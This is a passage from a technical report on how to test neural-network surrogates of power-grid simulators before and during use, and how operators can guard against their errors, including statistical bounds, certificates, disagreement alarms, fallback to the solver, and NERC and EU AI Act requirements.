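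This loss doesn't require solutions from a solver, so the team could alter the training grids freely. In one experiment, they removed two more randomly chosen lines or generators from each training case, which already had up to two missing. The simplest network improved, but the other two sometimes got worse. The team did not check whether the altered grids were still connected or had a solution. If a removal cuts off a group of customers from every generator, no voltages can balance the power there, so training is minimizing an error that cannot reach zero.

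Varying the electrical properties of the lines worked better. The team multiplied each line's values by a random factor, typically between about 0.9 and 1.1 for the network that benefited most. That network's error on the 500-bus grid fell by 54.6% after training on the 118-bus grid, and by 41.6% after training on all three. The simplest network, which does not use line properties, did not improve significantly.

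Averages also greatly understated the failure on the new grid. In the worst example that Sanghi and colleagues report, the imbalance averaged 17 per bus but reached 775 at one bus.

The experiment with random removals does not rule out that training on outages improves accuracy on new outages, because it tested the model on a larger grid rather than on new outages of a familiar grid. *PFΔ* came closer to testing this and found that adding single outages to the training data improved accuracy on double outages. A conventional solver had found solutions for all of those cases, so they did not test how a model behaves when a grid cannot be balanced.

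## How can a model be tested before it is used?

Most of the studies described so far test a surrogate on random cases, running both the surrogate and the solver and comparing the results. Suppose a surrogate stays within its permitted error in all of 3,000 independent cases. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a surrogate fails in 0.1% of cases, the chance that it passes 3,000 randomly chosen test cases without a failure is 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 such cases can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. For n cases without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so 300 cases only show that the rate is at most about 1%.

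Even a 0.1% error rate may be too high, because an operator that checks 1,000 contingencies every 10 minutes would get 144 wrong answers a day.

The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the cases were drawn. If 1% of the 3,000 cases have heavy load, that is only 30 cases, and even if the surrogate passes all of them, its failure rate at heavy load could still be as high as about 10%. In a hot summer when a fifth of the hours are heavily loaded, the overall failure rate could be 2%, or 20 times the original bound. If the sample contains no generator trips, the test sets no limit on how often the surrogate gets them wrong, so a leave-one-generator-out test is also needed.

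Repeated testing can also make a pass less convincing. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) trains networks to produce conditions that should guarantee a stable grid, then samples operating points that meet the conditions and looks for unstable ones. It adds any it finds to the training data and starts again. When a large final sample contains no unstable points, the paper calls the conditions "almost certainly valid". *Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) uses a similar procedure. Training on the failures is sensible, but each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A network that fails in 0.1% of cases has a 5% chance of passing a fresh 3,000-case test. If ten such networks take the test in turn, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

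A model should meet the pass mark on every test case, because averages can hide large errors. In one training run by Nosrati and colleagues, an ordinary physics-informed network had a relative error of 0.08% on its best trajectory and 3.70% on its worst, where the rotor angle was wrong by up to 3.7 degrees.

*Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* points out that, for steady-state surrogates, the pattern of the errors matters as well as their size. The power on a transmission line depends mainly on the difference between the voltage angles at its ends, divided by its reactance. If both predicted angles are 0.01 radians too high, the predicted power doesn't change, but if one is 0.01 too high and the other 0.01 too low, the power on a line with a reactance of 0.05 per unit is wrong by 0.4 per unit.

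### How an interface error grows inside a simulator

In *Verification and Validation of Physics-Informed Surrogate Component Models for Dynamic Power-System Simulation*, Ellinas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) calculate how small an error must be when a surrogate replaces one component and the solver still simulates the rest of the grid. They assume the interface error never exceeds a bound ε.

Let X be the error that has built up in the differential states and Y the error in the network's voltages. The network's equations limit Y:

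Y ≤ Kyz·ε + Kyx·X

Kyz measures how strongly the voltages react to an interface error, and Kyx how strongly they react to an error in the states. The voltage error then affects the motion of the machines:

dX/dt ≤ μ·X + Ly·Y

Here μ is the fastest rate at which the equations of motion can drive neighbouring states apart, and Ly measures how strongly a voltage error affects the motion. Substituting the limit on Y gives

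dX/dt ≤ α·X + Ly·Kyz·ε, where α = μ + Ly·Kyx

This works like a debt with compound interest. The interface error adds a fixed amount every second, and everything already owed grows at the rate α. If the error starts at zero, then after T seconds

X ≤ Ly·Kyz·Φ·ε, where Φ = (exp(αT) − 1)/α

Adding the voltage error gives the total deviation:

X + Y ≤ [(1 + Kyx)·Ly·Kyz·Φ + Kyz]·ε

The largest tolerable interface error is therefore the permitted deviation divided by the expression in square brackets. The table gives this limit for the illustrative values Ly = 1, Kyz = 0.5, Kyx = 0.2, α = 0.3 and a permitted deviation of 0.05.

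| Length of simulation | Φ | Deviation per unit of interface error | Tolerable interface error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 11.6 | 7.5 | 0.0067 |
| 10 seconds | 63.6 | 38.7 | 0.0013 |
| 20 seconds | 1,341 | 805 | 0.00006 |

Doubling the simulation from 5 to 10 seconds makes the accuracy requirement five times stricter, and a neural network probably cannot meet the requirement at 20 seconds. A surrogate that passes a test on a short simulation may therefore not be accurate enough for an event as long as the British blackout of August 2019.

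Meeting the bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a surrogate that fails to meet it may still work well. The bound assumes that errors always grow at their fastest possible rate, μ, but many errors die away on a well-damped grid. If a tester measures error size as the square root of the sum of squared errors, without weights, μ can't be negative for the swing equation, however strong the damping. Weighting angle and speed errors differently can give a less pessimistic result.

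The bound also assumes that small changes have proportionally small effects, which is not true of relays. An error of 0.01 Hz near 48.8 Hz can determine whether a simulation of the British grid disconnects customers, a difference of hundreds of megawatts. For a generator trip, the tester also has to re-estimate the constants for the grid without that generator.

### The same error in a weaker grid

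Ellinas and colleagues checked one prediction of the bound on a single generator connected by a line to a very large grid. They raised the turbine power from 0.70 to 0.78 and simulated eight seconds. They added an error directly to the generator's current, without using a neural network, so that the result would show only how the grid responds to the error.

The voltage at the generator equals the large grid's voltage plus a term proportional to the line's reactance times the current. The same current error therefore causes a larger voltage error in a weak grid, where the reactance is higher. The deviation in the weak grid was 2.3 times that in the strong one, with almost the same interface error.

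A contingency that removes equipment weakens the grid, which can reduce the interface error a surrogate is allowed. If two identical parallel lines connect a generator to the rest of the system, losing one doubles the reactance of the connection and roughly doubles Kyz. With the other constants unchanged, the tolerable interface error over five seconds falls from 0.0067 to about 0.0034. A surrogate that passes on the intact grid could therefore fail after the outage even if its accuracy has not changed.

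### Searching for the worst case

Random sampling is inefficient for finding large errors. A stressed case often combines several extremes, such as high load, a large angle and low voltage. If each of three independent inputs must lie in the most extreme 5% of its range, random sampling produces such a combination on average once in 8,000 cases, and a 3,000-case test will probably contain none.

Ellinas and colleagues searched for the cases that produce large errors. They trained physics-informed surrogates for three generator models, with two, four and six states, and defined a range for the starting conditions and disturbances. The search starts from a random case and calculates how the largest error along the trajectory would change if each input changed slightly. It then moves the inputs in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. This requires a solver that can compute derivatives.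 For solvers and hardware that can't, the team proposes a search that chooses the next regions to try based only on the measured errors.

Deliberate search found larger errors than random sampling did with the same number of trajectories. The largest errors were near the edges of the operating region. A generator trip elsewhere on the grid enters these surrogates as a sudden change in terminal voltage, so the search range has to include the voltages that large trips cause.

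The search may have missed larger errors, because it was limited to ten random starts and 100 trajectories per model, and a search that climbs towards larger errors can stop at a local peak. The results also don't measure how often large errors occur, since the search deliberately looks for them. An operator needs both random sampling from realistic conditions to estimate a failure rate and a search to find out how bad a failure can be.

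The team also generated test cases by looking for trajectories as different as possible from those already sampled. This helps prevent a test set from containing hundreds of nearly identical swings, though it doesn't target large errors.

These tests also confirmed that small residuals don't guarantee small trajectory errors. The largest interface mismatch was in one component of the current. Engineers describe a generator's current along two axes that turn with the rotor, so the components are sensitive to errors in rotor angle. For example, if the true components are 1.0 and 0.1, an angle error of 0.05 radians changes the larger one by less than 1% but raises the smaller one by about 50%.

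Ellinas and colleagues propose estimating the interface error from recorded events when no reference solver is available, though their study used simulated events in place of recordings. They used conformal calibration, which sets the width of an error range from the errors on a separate set of cases, and aimed to cover 95% of the true values. The standard version tended to cover less than that when the calibration set was small. A more cautious version was more reliable but gave wider ranges.

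The ε in the bound has to hold at every moment of the simulation, so a 95% range for each prediction is not enough. These surrogates predict at most 0.2 seconds ahead, so simulating five seconds takes at least 25 predictions. If each had an independent 5% chance of falling outside its range, all 25 would stay inside only 28% of the time. Real errors are correlated, so the true figure will differ, but a developer should calibrate the largest error over a whole trajectory, which is the error the bound uses.

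Ellinas and colleagues conclude that their surrogates are promising within restricted operating regions but are not yet general replacements for the conventional component models. Their evidence supports this, although it covers only single generators.

### What a certificate can add

A violation may exist even if a search finds none. Formal verification can rule out violations for some neural networks by calculating limits on the output that hold for every input in a region.

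For example, suppose a very small network outputs max(0, x) − x/2, where x can be anything from −1 to 1. The true output lies between 0 and 0.5. Bounding the two terms separately gives a range of −0.5 to 1.5, which is too wide but certain to contain every possible output. Splitting the inputs at zero, where the function has a kink, reduces the output to −x/2 on one half and x/2 on the other, which gives the exact range. Verification programs repeat this splitting for networks with thousands of kinks until they prove the required property, find a counterexample or run out of time.

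In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) tested steady-state surrogates for grids with 57 to 793 buses. They calculated an upper bound on how far the predicted dispatch could exceed its limits for any combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. These bounds were larger than the worst violations in test sets of 5,000 cases. Some of the difference may be violations that the tests missed, and some is because the calculation overestimates the worst violation.

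The team then added a quick version of the calculation to the training loss. For networks that predict generator settings, this cut the guaranteed worst violation of generators' power limits by at least 55%. The worst violation of their voltage limits fell to at most 10% of nominal voltage on every grid, and to zero on the 118-bus grid. So a guarantee can still allow a serious violation. It also applies only within the region, which here excludes outages and loads above nominal.

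Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026), in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, extend a certificate to line outages, again for the steady state. Their network trains only on the intact grid. To predict the voltages after a line is lost, the method uses the fact that removing a line has the same effect on the rest of the grid as leaving it in place and cancelling its flow with extra power at its two ends. That extra power depends on the voltages, which are unknown, so the method repeats two steps:

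1. Calculate the extra power from the latest estimate of the voltages.
2. Give the network the adjusted power at each bus and obtain a new estimate.

The estimates converge if each round multiplies the distance between any two candidate answers by at most L, a fixed number below 1. With L = 0.8, for example, 30 rounds shrink the distance to about 0.1% of its original size. L depends on the line and on how sharply the network's output responds to power at the line's ends. Rahman and colleagues calculate an upper limit on L for each line from the network's weights.

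The test covered outages of 177 of the 186 lines on a 118-bus grid, leaving out lines whose loss would split the grid. The calculated limit was below 1 for all but three outages. The paper's abstract states that the certified conditions held for every tested outage, but the results section reports the three exceptions. The method still converged for those three, which is possible because the calculated limit can be higher than the true value. The proof also requires the estimates to stay within a set region, which the published comparison of sensitivities does not establish by itself.

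Convergence doesn't mean that the answer is right. Suppose the network's own error on the intact grid is at most η for all the adjusted inputs. If E is the error in the final answer, one more round can shrink it to L·E but adds up to η. Since the answer no longer changes, E ≤ L·E + η, and so

E ≤ η/(1 − L)

The error can double when L = 0.5 and grow tenfold when L = 0.9. The published results fit this pattern. Errors stayed close to those on the intact grid for most of the lines shown, but grew noticeably for the lines with the highest L. A useful certificate would therefore also have to bound η, which Rahman and colleagues do not do.

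The method needs no training cases for each outage, which is its main advantage. It is only slightly faster, taking 0.22 milliseconds per case on a graphics processor, compared with 0.26 for the fastest full AC method on an ordinary processor. The paper leaves the loss of several lines to future work and does not test generator outages.

Certificates for trajectories are much less developed. *Learn and Verify* (2026) demonstrates one on the logistic equation, which describes growth that levels off. It trains one function to stay just above the true solution and another to stay just below it. If the upper function always rises faster than the equation requires, and the lower one always rises more slowly, the true solution can't cross either. A computer can check both conditions over the whole time span, using arithmetic that tracks rounding. In the published example, verification began to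 fail when the permitted error was between about 0.004 and 0.008.

That argument does not carry over directly to a generator, because it holds only if increasing one variable never slows the growth of another. A larger rotor angle usually makes the rotor accelerate less, which brings a stable swing back. Other methods can compute ranges that contain the solutions of such equations, but these ranges may widen quickly over a simulation of several seconds.

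### Judging new conditions without new simulations

A surrogate that passes today's tests may be used under different conditions next year. *Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether the share of unstable cases in a new set of operating conditions exceeds a tolerance, such as 5%, without simulating any of those conditions. The method does not predict individual trajectories.

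A neural network first learns from old cases whose trajectories are known. It compresses each operating condition into a short code that keeps information about stability. Suppose, to simplify, that the code exceeds some value in 10% of stable cases and 90% of unstable ones. If a fraction p of the new cases is unstable, the share of codes above that value will be

0.1·(1 − p) + 0.9·p

A share of 14% then implies p = 5%, and 18% implies p = 10%. The actual method compares whole distributions of codes and sets its alarm threshold by resampling old cases with known outcomes.

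The calculation works only if the codes have the same distribution as before within the stable cases and within the unstable cases. Suppose 10% of the new cases are unstable, but a new kind of instability means that only half of them get a high code. The share of high codes is again 14%, so the method would estimate that 5% of the cases are unstable. Nobody can check this assumption in use, because that requires the new trajectories.

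Zheng and colleagues also prove that every test of this kind needs such an assumption. Two grids can behave identically under all the old conditions, yet one stays stable under new conditions while the other collapses. The old trajectories and the new conditions are the same for both grids, so any test based only on them must give the same result for both. This applies directly to a generator whose trips are missing from the old data.

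On simulated short circuits in a 39-bus grid, the method raised a false alarm in 10% of trials when every new case was stable, which matched its target. It missed about 1% of the sets in which 20% of cases were unstable. A simpler approach that classified each case and compared the average predictions raised an alarm every time, even when all the cases were stable.

This test was favourable, though, because the team changed only the proportion of unstable cases, which guaranteed that the assumption held. A version of the network trained only to reconstruct trajectories did just as well. The network also took as input the state of the generators just after the fault cleared, which a planner could obtain for a hypothetical fault only by simulating the grid up to that point. In a separate test on a mass and spring, stronger forcing shifted the codes of the violating cases so much that the method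 raised alarms too early.

The absence of an alarm is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the grid is assumed safe until the data show otherwise. The published miss rate is for a set with 20% instability, four times the 5% tolerance. A set with 6% instability would also exceed the tolerance but would be much harder to detect.

Zheng and colleagues recommend simulating a sample and counting the unstable cases whenever there is enough computing time. By the calculation at the start of this section, 59 stable runs in a row would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of cases are unstable. At two minutes per run, that takes about two hours on one machine. Their method could still be useful for continuous monitoring. Its mathematics would also work if "unstable" were replaced with "surrogate error too large", which would address this section's question more directly,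 but the paper does not try this.

### When the solver is wrong

All these tests use the solver as the reference. If a surrogate matches its solver perfectly, it also reproduces every error in the solver's model of the grid. For any trajectory,

surrogate's error against the real grid ≤ its error against the solver + the solver's error against the real grid

Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, study the last term. They simulated a 68-bus grid twice, once as the operator models it and once as the "actual" grid. In their example, the operator's model assumes an inertia of 1.2 units and a damping of 0.15, while the actual values are 0.7 and 0.05, and the inverters' control settings also differ. By the slope formula from the second section, the same shortfall would make the actual generators slow down 1.7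 times as fast as the operator's solver predicts, and a surrogate trained on that solver would learn the slower fall.

The team then trained networks on 1,000 trajectories after random load steps. The networks predict the difference between the two simulations and add it to the operator's result. In a further experiment, the team changed the actual grid again and updated the networks with 50 new trajectories. The table gives typical errors for the operator's model alone and for two of the three corrections, one using a transformer and the other an older recurrent design.

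| Grid and model | Angle (radians) | Frequency (Hz) | Voltage (fraction of nominal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grid, operator's model | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.014 |
| Original grid, transformer correction | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Original grid, recurrent correction | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| Changed grid, operator's model | 0.177 | 0.101 | 0.014 |
| Changed grid, transformer correction | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.003 |
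| Changed grid, recurrent correction | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.001 |

The corrections removed most of the error, but the transformer, which was the most accurate of the three models on the original grid, was the least accurate on the changed one. A developer who relied on the original test would again have picked the wrong model.

The evidence is limited because the "actual" grid is also a simulation, and every disturbance is a load step. The correction also needs the first second of the difference between the real and simulated responses, so it can improve a forecast once an event has begun, but not a planner's study of a trip that hasn't happened.

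Testing against real measurements is also difficult, because the operator must reconstruct the power flow, the grid network, the control settings and the disturbance to replay an event. If the reconstruction is wrong, the model may learn to correct an error in the event record. The British investigation found that even the amount of generation lost can remain uncertain after an event.

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend testing each updated model on recorded disturbances kept out of its training, applying error thresholds, and comparing it with the existing operator model. The same recordings could test a surrogate. The tester should report the surrogate's difference from the solver separately from the solver's difference from the recording, because the two can cancel. If the solver puts the lowest frequency 0.05 Hz too high and the surrogate puts it 0.05 Hz below the solver's value, the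 surrogate matches the recording but may be wrong by 0.1 Hz in an event where the differences add.

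## What protects an operator when the model is wrong?

Even a surrogate that passes every test will sometimes be wrong in use, and the operator may have no way of noticing. A surrogate still returns an answer in cases where a solver would report that it did not converge. Jolotia and Pareek call such failures silent because the pretrained models they tested return a single answer with no error estimate or certificate of failure.

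### Checks that miss the error

An operator can check whether a surrogate's answer obeys the circuit laws without knowing the right answer. Jolotia and Pareek applied this check to LUMINA, the steady-state surrogate that predicts the lowest-cost dispatch, as they lengthened 12 lines on a 118-bus grid. At the original lengths, LUMINA's error in the generators' output was a fifth of the linear method's. At six times those lengths, it was 14.5 MW, or 1.8 times the linear method's. The power mismatch in LUMINA's answers was 136 MW at every length, so the check did not show when LUMINA became less accurate than the linear method.

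LUMINA's inputs do not include the resistance, reactance or rating of the lines, so its answer stayed the same while the correct dispatch changed. The check could not catch this error, because the mismatch was already 136 MW when the dispatch was accurate, and no threshold can separate good answers from bad ones that get the same score.

Checking the cost of a dispatch can be just as misleading. Jolotia and Pareek added a heavily used line between two nearby buses on a 2,000-bus grid. Before the addition, GridSFM's settings pushed the reactive power of the three closest generators past its limits by an average of 23% of their range. With the new line, that average rose to 482%, while the error in total generation cost stayed at 1.1%.

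A check is more useful when it includes something the model never learned. In the earlier governor example, substituting the network's prediction into the full equation would reveal the error immediately, because the equation includes the governors' limit. A large residual proves that something is wrong, but the prediction can still be wrong when the residual is small.

Operators can also compare each input with the training range, but being within that range does not guarantee accuracy. Jolotia and Pareek compared whole grids using five properties, such as the number of buses and the number of loops per bus. One new grid was within LUMINA's training range on all five, yet LUMINA's dispatch error was 17 times the linear method's, and the solver could balance the power flow for only 22% of its answers.

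For a generator trip, however, a range check needs no statistics. The operator knows which generator will trip in the simulation and can look up whether the training set contains trips of that generator. If it doesn't, the solver should run the case, whatever the surrogate predicts. This rule covers the gap that worries operators most, provided that developers publish what their training sets contain.

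### When two models disagree

Training two different networks on the same cases and comparing their predictions can reveal unfamiliar cases that aren't on any list. The two should agree near the training cases, because both fit the same data. Further away, the data no longer constrains them, so their predictions tend to differ.

Bhattacharva and Bagchi tested this idea with two of their Fourier operators, one with learned patterns and one with fixed patterns. If the two predicted trajectories are ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, the disagreement is

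d = ‖ŷ₁ − ŷ₂‖ / [½ · (‖ŷ₁‖ + ‖ŷ₂‖)]

A d of 0.2 means the predictions differ by a fifth of their average size. The formula does not use the true trajectory, so an operator can calculate d for a case that no solver has run. Bhattacharva and Bagchi trained each network three times with different random seeds and averaged d over the three pairs.

They applied the alarm to the test set in which all 41 heavily loaded cases were new to the models. The models disagreed by at most 0.206 on the 159 normal cases and by at least 0.327 on the heavily loaded ones, so any threshold between those values catches all 41 without a false alarm. The normal cases were also faults on lines that had none in training, but the models predicted them fairly well, so the alarm was right not to flag them.

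This is a very good result for a method that needs so little computation, but the sample is small. By the calculation in the previous section, no false alarms in 159 independent cases shows with 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about 1.9%, so an operator who checks 1,000 contingencies could still get about 19 false alarms each time. No misses in 41 cases puts the miss rate below about 7%, but the true uncertainty is larger because the heavily loaded cases cluster on a few lines.

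The perfect score also came from averaging all six networks. Two of the three pairs separated the groups completely on their own, but the third had a narrow overlap. Bhattacharva and Bagchi could see the gap between 0.206 and 0.327 because they knew which cases were heavily loaded. An operator would have to set the threshold in advance, probably from normal cases alone, without knowing how far above the normal values the first dangerous case would fall.

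Detecting the unfamiliar cases did not make the predictions any better. Even the average of the two networks' predictions had an error of 0.835 at heavy load. Averaging helps when two errors point in different directions and partly cancel:

(error of the average)² = average of the two squared errors − ¼ · (gap between the predictions)²

The two networks had average errors of 0.861 and 0.828. If we treat these averages as coming from a single case, the formula gives a gap between the networks of about 0.25 times the size of the true trajectory. So they differed from each other less than a third as much as either differed from the truth. Disagreement can show that a case is unfamiliar, but an operator shouldn't read it as an estimate of the error.

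Two models can also make the same error and so not disagree. If neither has training cases in which the governors run out of reserve, both may continue the same straight line past that point, and d would be zero. Two copies of LUMINA would both miss the effect of longer lines, since neither receives the lengths. Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake in the solver's model of the grid, because both networks learned from that solver.

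Bhattacharva and Bagchi tested the alarm on only one kind of shift from the training data, heavy load. A line outage or a generator trip might cause as much disagreement as heavy load, or much less.

### An interval around each prediction

An alarm divides cases into two groups, while an operator deciding how much reserve to hold may want a margin, such as a lowest frequency of 49.3 Hz give or take 0.1 Hz. Conformal calibration, which Ellinas and colleagues used for the currents that a surrogate passes to a simulator, produces such margins in four steps:

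1. Set aside some cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. For each of them, calculate a score, |r − r̂|/σ, where r is the true value, r̂ is the prediction and σ is a rough guess at how difficult the case is.
3. Sort the scores and find the value q that about 95% of them do not exceed.
4. For a new case, report the interval from r̂ − qσ to r̂ + qσ.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and q is the 95th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of landing in the lowest 95, in which case the interval contains the true value. This holds even if the model is poor, though its intervals will be wide.

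The argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probabilities. This assumption fails as soon as the grid's conditions change.

Even when the 95% coverage holds, it is an average over all cases. If 1% of cases are heavily loaded, the intervals could miss every one of them and still reach 95% by covering 96% of the normal cases. In a summer when a fifth of the cases are heavily loaded, the same intervals would cover only 77%. A larger σ for difficult cases would widen their intervals, but choosing it requires knowing how difficult those cases are.

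Ellinas and colleagues tested a more cautious version for small calibration sets, and it added little width. The average widths they plot for both versions are between about 0.09 and 0.10 per unit.

Statisticians have a partial remedy for changed conditions, which is to give each calibration case a weight:

weight = share of such cases in use / share of such cases in calibration

In the summer example, a heavily loaded case gets a weight of 20%/1% = 20, and a normal one gets 80%/99% = 0.81. With 1,000 calibration cases, ten are heavily loaded, and together they have a fifth of the total weight. If those ten also have the largest errors, the width of the interval depends on the third-largest error. A safety margin based on so few cases is unreliable, but the cases are at least relevant.

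If a generator's trips never appear in the calibration set, their share of the set is zero and their weight is undefined. The set has no errors from those trips to reweight, however many load steps and short circuits it contains. Without a further assumption, only an interval of unlimited width guarantees 95% coverage.

One could assume that generators resemble each other. A leave-one-generator-out test on a grid with ten generators gives one worst error for each generator held out. If an eleventh generator were interchangeable with these, its worst error would be equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking, so the largest of the ten errors would be at least as large with a probability of about 91%. Reaching 95% would take 19 generators. But real generators are not interchangeable, and the largest one on a grid is the least like the others and the most important to predict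 correctly.

### Handing flagged cases to the solver

Whichever method flags a case, the safest next step is to run the solver on it. If the solver takes Tₛ seconds per case, the surrogate takes Tₘ, and a fraction f of the cases go to the solver, then

speedup = Tₛ / (Tₘ + f·Tₛ)

The table uses the times Arowolo and colleagues measured on their nine-bus grid, 0.20 seconds for the solver and 0.00063 seconds for the surrogate. The last column assumes the alarm needs six networks that run at the surrogate's speed.

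| Share of cases sent to the solver | Speedup with one network | Speedup with six networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 317 | 53 |
| 1% | 76 | 35 |
| 5% | 19 | 15 |
| 10% | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.98 |

Sending one case in ten to the solver reduces a speedup of more than 300 to less than 10. A faster surrogate would hardly help, because even if it took no time, the speedup could not exceed 1/f, where f is the fraction of cases sent to the solver. Once an operator uses a fallback, the false-alarm rate matters more than the surrogate's speed.

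The average also hides the fact that many flags can come at once. An operator's contingencies all start from the grid's present state, so if that state is heavily loaded and outside the training range, the alarm will probably flag most of them. At two minutes per run, checking 1,000 contingencies within ten minutes takes 200 machines. If only a tenth are flagged, it takes 20, but the operator may need all 200 on the hottest day of the year. The surrogate would then save computing time on ordinary days without reducing the number of machines the operator must have ready.

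Sending every generator trip to the solver would take a similar amount of computing time. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT's review of how it uses such methods, reports that the Texas operator manages about 1,250 generation units. Simulating the trip of each one at two minutes per run would occupy 250 machines for ten minutes. An operator could reduce this by simulating only the larger units or those that are running, but the surrogate would still save computing time mainly on line faults and load changes.

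No alarm catches every error, so it makes sense to check some unflagged cases too. Suppose the operator picks ten unflagged cases at random from each round of 1,000 and runs the solver on them. With a round every ten minutes, that is 1,440 checks a day. If the surrogate is right in all of them, its error rate on unflagged cases that day was probably below about 0.2%, though the real bound is looser because consecutive rounds resemble each other. These checks still have an advantage over any test before use, because the cases come from the conditions the operator actually faces, including the generator trips on its list.

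Another option for steady-state problems is to use the surrogate's answer as the solver's starting point. The solver then either converges to a proper solution or reports a failure, so the surrogate's mistakes can waste time but don't make the solution less accurate. Jolotia and Pareek point to one such failure, a published test on a 10,000-bus grid in which a solver started from GridSFM's answer never converged.

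### The price of a missed collapse

If the surrogate wrongly predicts instability, the solver corrects the mistake a few minutes later, and the only harm is one unnecessary solver run. The harm is greater if the operator acts before the solver finishes and needlessly pays expensive plants to run or disconnects customers.

When the surrogate predicts that the grid will survive a contingency that would actually cause a collapse, nobody looks at the case again. The operator leaves the grid as it is, and the mistake is discovered only if the contingency happens. Even successful load shedding cut power to 1.15 million customers in Britain in 2019.

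Let p be the chance that an unflagged case hides an instability, q the chance that the contingency occurs before the next check, C the cost of the blackout and c the cost of a solver run. Running the solver is worthwhile if

p · q · C > c

A generator that trips about once in two years has a chance of roughly 1 in 100,000 of tripping in any ten minutes. Suppose a blackout costs €100 million, a solver run costs €0.10, and p is the probability that the trip would cause a blackout the model missed. The run is then worth its price whenever p is above 1 in 10,000. These amounts are illustrative, and the calculation ignores harm that money can't measure, but it suggests that operators should tolerate many false alarms to avoid one miss. Showing that p is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 relevant test cases without a miss.

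A surrogate used only for screening can still expose the operator to its errors if its results determine which cases the solver skips. When the surrogate misses a dangerous case, the solver never runs it and so can't catch the mistake. If the surrogate only sets the order in which the solver runs the full list, a mistake causes a delay.

### What the North American standards require

NERC's TPL planning standards and the rules of regional reliability councils specify which disturbances planners must consider, as described in ESIG's training slides. The slides list generator trips as one of the few basic categories that cover most real disturbances. According to the slides, planning contingencies often leave out equipment that comes back into service, and cascades are difficult to model. A planner could therefore follow the rules and still leave out the case where data centres reconnect all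 at once.

As it stood in 2025, the main standard in the series, TPL-001, required planners to assess their grids every year, including by simulating stability. The most basic events it lists are losses of a single component, such as a generator, a line or a transformer. Another category covers the loss of a second component after one generator is already out and operators have readjusted the grid. So a surrogate trained without generator trips can't cover even the most basic events on its own.

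TPL-001 let planners simulate only the listed contingencies they expected to be most severe, as long as they could give their reasons. A screening surrogate could make this selection and leave the simulations to the solver. The planner would have to justify relying on the surrogate, but the standard set no limit on how often the selection could leave out a dangerous case.

In 2025, another standard, MOD-033, required planning coordinators to compare the planning models they maintain for their areas with the grid's recorded response to a real event at least once every 24 months. It also required them to have guidelines for deciding when a difference was unacceptable and how to resolve it. These requirements applied to the model inside the solver, not to a surrogate trained on that model. If a coordinator then corrects a generator's settings, the surrogate will keep predicting the response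 under the old settings until someone retrains it.

NERC's May 2026 alert on computational loads could also make surrogates out of date. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), from one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, reports that the alert sets out seven actions companies must take on modelling, studying, protecting and controlling such loads. The alert addresses AI as a load on the grid, not as a tool for running it. But once planners change their models of data centres, training cases simulated with the old models no longer match the new ones.

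Cybersecurity rules may constrain a surrogate more directly than either planning standard. ERCOT must comply with NERC's standards for protecting critical infrastructure, and it says in its review that their definitions may need to change before protected equipment can move to the cloud, where other industries do most of their heavy machine-learning work. ERCOT also expects that data not previously considered sensitive may need stronger security and backup once critical decisions depend on it. Such data would presumably include the inputs to a surrogate that helps decide whether the grid is secure.

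### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when operators use it as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. Providers of such systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use training and test data that are sufficiently representative for the purpose, keep logs, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. The Act lists backup plans among the ways to make a system robust, and a solver that takes over flagged cases would be one. If operators used the surrogate to assess generator trips, a training set without any trips would be hard to defend as representative.

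These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay is meant to ensure the necessary standards and support are in place first.

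Another law firm's briefing, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), adds that the Act will not apply to high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Surrogates need retraining whenever the grid changes, so it matters whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Retraining the same network on new cases looks like maintenance, but adding generator trips as a new kind of input looks more like a design change.

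Whether a surrogate counts as high-risk depends on the meaning of "safety component". According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system qualifies if its purpose is a safety function or if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interprets the term narrowly. As McCann FitzGerald explain, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Systems that only inform, support or optimise are excluded. The company using the system must also be officially designated a "critical entity" under a separate directive, so the same surrogate could be high-risk at one company but not at another.

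The European Commission's examples for electricity are similar to a screening surrogate but do not settle the matter. The table lists four, taken from the Commission's online guide and McCann FitzGerald's summary.

| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Warns the control centre of an impending outage, as one precaution among several | No |
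| Forecasts energy demand, with safety functions handled separately | No |
| Forecasts imbalances, for example every 15 minutes, under human supervision | No |

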